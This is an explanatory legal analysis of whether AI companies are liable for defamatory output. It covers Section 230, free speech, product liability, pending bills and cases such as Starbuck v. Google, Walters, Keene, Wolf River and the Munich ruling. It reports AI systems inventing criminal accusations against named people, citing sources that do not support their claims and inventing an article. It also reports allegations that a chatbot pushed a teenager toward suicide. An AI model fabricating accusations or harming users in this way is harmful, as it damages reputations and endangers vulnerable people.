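Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* makes the main argument against Section 230 immunity. In an excerpt, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, he accepts that a model derives its words from other people's writing, but argues that all writers do the same. Courts protect a blogger who reposts someone else's text from the internet, but he argues they would not protect one who assembled a new accusation from single words on many different pages.

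He also makes two arguments from fairness. Readers of a defamatory blog post know that the blogger wrote it, even if they found it through Google, but they may trust a chatbot's answer because of the company behind it. And if Section 230 covered the answer, it would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person", since there is no human author to sue. Someone who republishes the accusation could still be liable, but that does not help a person whose neighbors each read it privately.

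Volokh and Bambauer returned to the subject in their July 2026 discussion of Starbuck's case. According to its summary, the discussion explains why Section 230 offers "no protection for AI-generated content". That wording is firmer than the "likely" in Volokh's earlier title.

The most useful ruling so far came in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, and they alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate the ads. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his opinion.

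Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Meta's tool he wanted an ad asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced ads with that phrase but also wrote new ones, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income. Seeborg wrote that Meta's tools would not have produced such language "without the inspiration from the scammers", but that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

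This reasoning would help Starbuck even if someone on his side asked leading questions. Asking how many victims he has may prompt an accusation, but it does not supply the eight women, the police investigation or the newspaper articles. As a separate defense, Google could still use the question to argue that he invited the answer.

*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and his decision does not bind a Delaware judge. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, which he decided the same day, he applied Section 230 because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote.

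Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' suit in June, because treating Meta as a creator of the ads made it a securities case, and federal law bars such claims under state law. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 causes the claim to fail on other grounds. Starbuck has a similar difficulty. Emphasizing that a machine made up the accusations helps him get past Section 230, but he must then show that someone at Google acted with actual malice.

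### When a model misreads a page or repeats its user

Summaries are harder to classify. Volokh acknowledges in a footnote that Section 230 may cover AI output that accurately restates its source, even in different words. He credits another law professor, Derek Bambauer, with the distinction between repackaging existing content and producing "new semantic content".

On that view, Google's protection depends largely on whether Gemini repeated a falsehood or introduced it. If a blog falsely reported that Starbuck had an assault conviction and Gemini summarized the post correctly, Google would have a reasonable claim to protection. But if a news article reported that Google's AI had *falsely* accused him of assault and Gemini left out "falsely", the summary would make an accusation that the article didn't. Starbuck could then argue that Google created that accusation, even though every other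 word came from the article.

Google would answer with *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley had found a Google search result that put his name right after a reference to a child indecency case. His own case was only listed next to that one in a set of Texas court decisions, and Google's software had joined text from the two entries in its preview. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it was only reproducing text from another site.

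So Google can escape liability for an excerpt that gives a badly misleading impression, at least when all the words come from the source. An AI summary is different because the model writes its own sentences. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* distinguishes traditional search from AI Overviews this way. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh says US law would allow liability for Google's AI but not for its search engine. The law firm Crowell & Moring is more cautious in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), warning companies that an AI summary of user reviews may count as new content but saying that courts have yet to answer the question.

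Protection is easiest to justify when a model only repeats its user's words. If a user types a false story about Starbuck and asks Gemini to correct the spelling, the user supplied the accusation. Goldman reads *Bouck* as leaving room for protection here, since he contrasts new output with verbatim copying of what a user provided. The harm would usually be slight because the only reader already knew the story, but it could be greater on a social network. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, looks at X, where users ask the company's own chatbot whether viral posts are true. X could more easily claim protection for a user's false post than for its chatbot's answer about it.

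Many conversations mix the user's words with the model's. On October 9, a user asked Gemini about the ages of Starbuck's alleged victims, and its answer described one of them as a minor. If the user had introduced the alleged victims, Google could say that part came from someone else, but it could not say that about the age. Most of the 22 statements seem to be inventions, because Starbuck says no source for them exists, but the missing prompts could change the analysis for some.

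### The case for protecting AI companies

Some lawyers would give AI companies more protection. Jess Miers argued for this in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), in response to the technology policy scholar Matt Perault, who considers a chatbot a co-creator of its output. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes her as saying that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions" the user enters.

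Her argument works better for a user who asks for a defamatory story than for one who asks an open question. Someone who asks whether Starbuck has been accused of assault has not supplied an accusation. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also side with Perault, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Their opinion is not binding, but it weakens the argument that Congress meant to protect software that writes its own text.

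Reason, the libertarian magazine that hosts Volokh's blog, raises the possibility that the chatbot itself could be "another" content provider, because Google cannot predict every answer Gemini gives. But the definition covers a "person or entity", and Gemini is a product with no legal existence apart from Google. Accepting the idea would also leave a defamed person with nobody to sue.

The practical arguments for protection are better than the textual ones. GZERO Media quotes a warning that companies may sharply limit what their products do if any prompt can lead to "lengthy, costly litigation". If Google faced enough lawsuits, it could make Gemini refuse all questions about living people.

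Volokh acknowledges in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing any claims will bring many more, sound or not. He thinks perhaps the best argument for immunity is that a chatbot gives a useful first attempt at research, which the user can then check (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*). This argument applies better to careful journalists than to readers who never check.

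### Who is the speaker when someone else runs Gemma?

People in this debate mostly assume that the company that built the model also delivers its answers, as Google does with the Gemini app and AI Studio. But when someone runs a downloaded copy of Gemma, Google never receives the question or sends the answer.

When someone else runs a model that Google released, Google could reasonably say that it published nothing and only supplied a tool, much as a software company supplies a word processor. The comparison is imperfect because the model, unlike a word processor, can generate a rape accusation that its user did not write. Still, releasing a file of numerical settings is very different from communicating a particular sentence about Starbuck.

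If another company built Gemma into its own app, that company delivered the answer and might be the more natural defendant. Section 230 would not clearly protect either that company or Google. The law's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content, so both could count as creators.

This could matter a great deal for the Gemma statements, because the complaint does not specify where the user accessed the model. Google has little basis for this defense if the user accessed it in AI Studio, but may have a good one if the user ran it on a private computer, in which case Section 230 may never come up.

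### Is chatbot output speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, including damages awarded by courts. Boies Schiller Flexner notes that AI companies have emphasized it more than Section 230. Whether it covers a chatbot's output is unsettled, partly because a machine has no opinions of its own.

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output is probably protected in much the same way as human writing, because the people who build a model and those who read its answers have free speech interests even if the model has none. The free speech group FIRE makes a similar case in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information. But Volokh adds that the usual exceptions to this protection apply, including the one for defamation.

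The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company's chatbots had pushed him to do it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech".

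Conway declined to decide at that stage whether the output was speech, which is why The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025) adds "at least for now". Calvert called the ruling unfortunate in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes her analysis as cursory. FIRE filed its brief in June 2025 to support an early appeal.

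Higher courts will not resolve the question in that case. In January 2026, Garcia settled with the company, its two founders and Google, also a defendant, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge then dismissed the suit, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). Calvert still considers the speech question potentially decisive for such cases, writing in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most claims like Garcia's.

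A ruling that Gemini's output is speech would help Google much less against Starbuck. The First Amendment's main protection for a defendant sued by a public figure is the actual malice rule, which both sides accept for now. If a court instead decided that the output was not speech, Starbuck could argue that he does not have to prove actual malice. Google therefore has good reason not to argue that Gemini's output isn't speech.

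Google also has to be careful about claiming the speech as its own, because Section 230 protects only information from someone else:

| How a court might treat the output | Section 230 | Actual malice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own speech | Probably no protection | Applies |
| Another person's words that Google passed on | Protects Google | Makes no difference, because the claim has already failed |
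| Text that is nobody's speech | Probably no protection, since Google still helped create the information | Might not apply |

Courts have already faced this conflict in suits over social media. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, even though a user had made the video. Delaware's state courts do not have to follow that decision, but if they did, Google could hardly claim Section 230 protection for paragraphs that its model wrote.

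A company could also lose on both grounds. In *Meta v. Bonta*, Judge Davila held that social media platforms' algorithms were not protected expression, a ruling now on appeal. In a follow-up to *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, Crowell & Moring asks whether AI features that modify users' content might have neither form of protection.

### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim would depend on whether Google took reasonable care in building and testing its models. A product liability claim would depend on whether the model was defectively designed, which often means showing that a safer design was feasible. Neither would depend on what anyone at Google knew about a statement, so Starbuck's side could argue about search, filters and refusals instead.

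In the abstract of *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh says a serious drawback of claims about design is that judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs were feasible. He points out that they already do this for cars, medicines and surgery. But AI companies may replace their products every few months, which carmakers usually don't do.

Another problem with applying product liability here is that it developed for injuries to people and property, not to reputations. Conway allowed Garcia's product claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. A false accusation is harmful because of what it expresses, so Google would argue that Conway's distinction rules out a product claim over one.

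Neither approach would help Starbuck much while courts treat AI output as speech. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of defamation. A judge would probably be just as skeptical of a defamation claim relabeled as a product defect claim. A private person would benefit more, because they would not have to prove actual malice.

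### Bills in Congress

Congress has not settled whether AI companies are liable for what their systems write. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, but it did not become law. In February 2026, Baughman wrote that no federal legislation on AI had emerged and that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to AI output.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in the fall of 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The bill would also override state AI laws. Even if it passed, it might not affect Starbuck's claim, because defamation law applies to everyone, not just AI companies, but that would depend on the final wording.

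In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House and Senate plans were both still drafts when these reports appeared. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* recommends a narrower approach, in which Congress would first address specific, well-defined harms while courts work out the general rules.

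A new law might also come too late for this case. Courts usually presume that a statute changing people's liability does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the last of the 22 statements dates from October 2025.

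## How have other courts dealt with false statements by AI?

Plaintiffs have won some early rulings over false statements by AI, but as of early December 2026 there is no public report of a US court awarding damages for such a statement. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American suit to reach a decision on the evidence. The clearest defeat for an AI company came in Germany, where a Munich court ordered Google in May 2026 to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews.

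| Case | False claim | Who saw it | Warning to the company | Actual malice required? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | A radio host embezzled money | One user, who soon disbelieved it | None | Yes | OpenAI won after discovery |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (Maryland) | An educator was a convicted terrorist | Unclear | Unclear | Not decided | Sent to arbitration |
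| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota) | The state sued a solar company for deceptive practices | Customers, who canceled | Unclear | Not decided | Back in state court |
| *Keene v. Google* (Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence | Several people he names | From May 27, 2025 | Yes | Partly survived dismissal |
| Munich publishers v. Google (Germany) | Two publishers ran subscription scams | Searchers nobody had to identify | From February 2, 2026 | No such rule | Injunction; Google plans to appeal |
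| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | Crimes and sexual misconduct | Mostly unidentified people | Yes, but the letters are not public | Yes | Survived dismissal |

### Cases that ended without an answer

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland in July 2023. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had combined information about him with information about Jeffrey Battle, who went to prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. Quinn Emanuel quotes the AI summary, in which an introduction of "The Aerospace Professor" is followed by "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each part was true of one of the men, but the word "however" made both parts appear to describe the same person.

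On October 23, 2024, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private proceeding decided by an arbitrator instead of a judge. Arbitrators seldom publish their decisions, so the public may never learn whether Microsoft was liable. Courts order arbitration when the parties have agreed to it, and companies often put such agreements in their terms of use. A plaintiff who has an account with the company may therefore have given up the right to sue in court, though someone who never used its products usually hasn't.

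Other disputes ended even earlier. The law review article *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses Battle and Walters alongside the dispute involving Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of bribery. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, but no court ruled on his complaint. Starbuck and Meta settled his suit against the company.

The lack of damages awards is weak evidence that plaintiffs cannot win, because few suits have been filed and any money paid in a settlement or arbitration would not appear in court records. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits filed in the US in the two years before November 2025.

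Two other pending suits extend AI defamation beyond direct accusations, according to Quinn Emanuel. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, partly because ChatGPT had credited it with an interview that never took place. The Wall Street Journal could make a similar complaint about the article that Google's AI allegedly invented about Starbuck. In January 2026, a woman filed a class action against xAI over sexualized images that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly made from her photographs. She argues that people would mistake the images for real ones.

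### Plaintiffs who lost business

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, has a kind of evidence that Starbuck lacks. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had canceled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, PPC Land reported. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company alleges that an AI Overview made up the lawsuit and cited sources that did not support it.

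These customers would answer most of the objections Google raised against Starbuck. They were strangers with an ordinary reason to look up the company, and they acted on what they read. Even the Georgia judge in *Walters*, who asked whether the reader had believed the output, might have accepted a canceled contract as proof.

The amount of harm is harder to establish. A letter served with the complaint put the damage for 2024 at $24.7 million, and Wolf River later claimed between $110 million and $210 million. Quinn Emanuel describes the documented cancellations as worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company would have to account for most of the rest in other ways, such as by showing that it lost sales because people who saw the summary never called.

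Wolf River may have an easier time proving fault. If the court treats it as a private company rather than a public figure, it would only have to show that Google was negligent. Google could respond as OpenAI did in *Walters*, by having an expert describe its efforts to reduce errors. Quinn Emanuel adds that even private plaintiffs may need to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages when the statement concerns a matter of public interest. That would matter less to Wolf River, which can point to canceled contracts as evidence of actual losses.

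The case has moved slowly because the two sides fought over which court should hear it. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to respond. Google later moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to be sent back. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, large companies tend to prefer federal court, partly to avoid local bias and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had acted too late and returned the case to Minnesota's courts.

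Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 over an AI Overview that allegedly listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. According to the Canadian radio station CKOM, he learned of the summary in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia confronted him with it and canceled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologized.

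The accusations are much like those against Starbuck, but MacIsaac can name an organization that read them and a booking he lost as a result. He also faces an easier legal standard. In *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the American actual malice rule, so he can win without proving what Google knew.

### *Keene v. Google*

The closest American parallel to Starbuck's suit is that of James Keene, the author whom AI Overviews apparently confused with Larry Hall, the prisoner he befriended. The judge treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on certain subjects, so he too must prove actual malice. But his case is in federal court in Chicago, which applies the stricter plausibility test.

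Google asked the judge, Thomas Durkin, to dismiss the suit. Mealey's (2026) reported that, in a brief filed on January 12, 2026, the company argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, because disclaimers accompany them. Google also called the summaries starting points for research. In September, Durkin let part of the suit proceed. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

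Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. In it, he states that the court had dismissed an exhibit to his original complaint on Google's motion, so he left out that exhibit and the allegations tied to it. He also added statements from 2026 and named people who allegedly saw the same or similar summaries. If they confirm this, Keene will have much better evidence of publication than Starbuck has offered so far.

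Keene's allegations about Google's knowledge are also more specific. He says he complained on May 27 and 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and that Google "privately apologized", calling the statements an unknown error by its AI. If he can prove this, someone at Google knew about the claims and accepted that they were false. An Overview from June 15, 2026, allegedly still said he was serving a life sentence. Google could answer that it tried to fix the error and failed.

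Some of the newer statements may be harder to sue over. In July and September 2026, Overviews allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever selling guns, facing a gun charge or being a kingpin. But he met Hall while serving a sentence for a drug offense of his own, so Google could argue that "kingpin" exaggerates a true story. Starbuck says he has no criminal record, which makes that argument harder for Google to use against him.

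It is unclear how much money Keene is seeking. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his complaint, but for "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph. If the periods are meant to be commas, the second figure is a hundred times the first.

### What the Munich court decided

In the German case, when someone typed "Verlagshaus24", the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On January 20, 2026, the AI Overview for the suggested search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies and included advice not to pay unjustified bills. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

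The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. In the meantime, other versions of the Overview had begun to appear with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

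On May 28, the Munich I Regional Court granted most of the injunction that the two companies requested. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the Overviews as Google's own statements. Google had relied on earlier decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which make a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after it learns of an obvious violation. The reason for that rule was that a search engine can't easily check countless pages written by strangers. The Munich judges reasoned that Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it, and that people can use the internet well without Overviews.

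They also pointed out that none of the linked pages had connected the publishers to the other companies. If Google were not responsible for that claim, the publishers would have had nobody to sue. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on a University of Oxford law blog, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual.

The biggest difference from American law is that, under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, people can demand an end to a violation of their rights even if the violator is not at fault. The court therefore did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew or how careful the company had been. It considered whether Google might have to check a summary only after someone complained, but the answer made no difference because the publishers had complained.

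The German ruling does not show that Google would have to pay damages, because the publishers did not ask for any in this proceeding and German law generally requires intent or negligence to award them. In Delaware, Starbuck has to win his damages case, including on the question of malice, before he can expect a court to consider an injunction.

The publishers also had less to prove because they wanted only temporary relief, for which they had to make their facts credible but did not need a full trial. Emails with the summaries attached and a printout of a results page were enough to show that the Overviews had appeared. The publishers also submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies, which Google did not specifically rebut. They did not need a customer to say that he had read or believed the summary.

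Google had some evidence in its favor, including reviews in which customers complained of unfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court replied that unhappy customers are not the same as customers tricked into subscribing, and that a review site does not verify what people post.

The order forbids eight of the ten claims the first publisher listed, as they appeared in the two January summaries. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It had argued that there was no danger of repetition because the text no longer appeared. German courts usually presume that a violation will happen again unless the violator signs a promise to pay a penalty for any repeat, which Google had not done.

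### Free speech and Google's appeal

The Munich court held that Google, though a foreign company, can in principle rely on the free speech guarantee in Germany's constitution. This mattered because the judges classified some of the accusations, including the one about dubious business practices, as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact.

They still gave Google's interest little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction, and because Google offered AI search mainly as a business. The opinion also rested on the false connection to other companies. An American court would not weigh the two sides' interests afresh in a public figure's suit, because the actual malice rule already sets the balance.

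In its judgment of May 28, the court considered Google's free speech interest but gave more weight to the publishers' interest in their reputation. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) describes a broader ruling that denied AI statements any free speech protection, and dates it June 12.

Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that the case concerned narrow, specific errors, not the basic operation of AI Overviews, according to TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The court refused to limit its order to Germany, although TechHelp.ca notes that this does not make it a worldwide ban.

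PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* also describes an earlier, similar claim in Germany. In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused plastic surgeons an injunction over an Overview about a medical procedure. The court found that the text was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview. The Munich and Frankfurt decisions are therefore compatible, although neither binds other German courts.

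### Are search summaries easier to sue over than chatbot answers?

Google's AI search summaries probably give plaintiffs a stronger defamation claim than chatbot answers do, mainly because ordinary people see them without meaning to consult a chatbot. A customer checking on a solar company types its name into Google and finds the summary above the links. That customer could testify that the statement was published and perhaps that it caused harm. Someone who questions Gemma about Starbuck's supposed victims would be much less useful to him as a witness. The Volokh Conspiracy made a related distinction on the day Starbuck sued, between people whom an output might deceive and people who are only testing the AI.

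A company also has less reason to blame the user after a short search than after a long chatbot conversation, which can contain many prompts that Google could describe as provocation. The Munich search paired the publisher's name with the leading word "scam", but Google's own autocomplete had suggested that word. The court also held that it could define what Google must stop saying without the exact query.

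A plaintiff suing over a search summary still needs screenshots or logs, because the text can change from one search to the next, as the Munich summaries did within six days. In the US, Section 230 might also protect Google when a summary accurately repeats a false statement from a web page, though Wolf River alleges that the AI made up the claim about the company.

The effect of warnings is uncertain for both products. They helped OpenAI win *Walters*, but Adams and Durkin refused to assume at the start of a case what users had seen. The Munich court went further and rejected the defense even for users who know they should check the links. It compared them to newspaper readers who see only the front page. The judges wrote that an Overview makes sense on its own and would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

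Google's public comments make its position harder to defend. In response to the Munich ruling, it said that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", according to Security Management. In the Keene case, it argues that ordinary users would not take the same product's answers as fact. Both claims can be true, but people have a reason to believe false answers from a product that is usually accurate.

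The type of product does not explain all of these differences. Wolf River is a business that can lose customers, MacIsaac is suing under Canadian law, and the Munich publishers did not have to prove fault. Keene also sued over search summaries, but he still faces the actual malice rule. Battle's claim also concerned a search engine, but he never got a public ruling on it.

Starbuck's complaint leaves open whether the biography that a member of the mothers' group found came from an AI Overview. If it did, that part of his case would be much more like Wolf River's, and the comparison might help him.

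### How much of Starbuck's success comes from Delaware's rules?

Delaware's low pleading standard explains much of Starbuck's success, but Keene's case suggests that a similar suit can also survive the stricter federal test. Both judges declined to decide at the start whether warnings had made the statements harmless, so Starbuck's success on that issue, at least, does not seem to depend on suing in Delaware.

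Starbuck depends more on the standard to show who received the statements. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams inferred from Gemini's user count that other people had seen all 22. A federal judge could have found that inference implausible. Starbuck would then have had only the unidentified third party of August 15 and the two strangers as recipients, which might have saved part of his claim and ended the rest.

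The same is true of malice. Adams gave Starbuck the benefit of the doubt on the unseen letters and the alleged engineered bias, but Keene's account of his complaints and Google's apology does not require similar guesses.

Minnesota's rules may help Wolf River in a similar way. In *Walsh v. U.S. Bank* (2014), the state's supreme court declined to adopt the federal plausibility test. Google may therefore have lost a better chance of early dismissal by trying too late to move the case to federal court, although a federal judge would probably have considered the canceled contracts enough to show harm.

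Surviving a motion to dismiss has not reliably led to victory. Walters also survived one, as Haynes Boone recounts, but later lost on the evidence. A stricter standard might have changed what Starbuck disclosed more than whether his case continued. In federal court, if his lawyers' letters and the saved conversations support what he says, he could have attached them to his complaint or added them in an amended version, as Keene did with his new statements.
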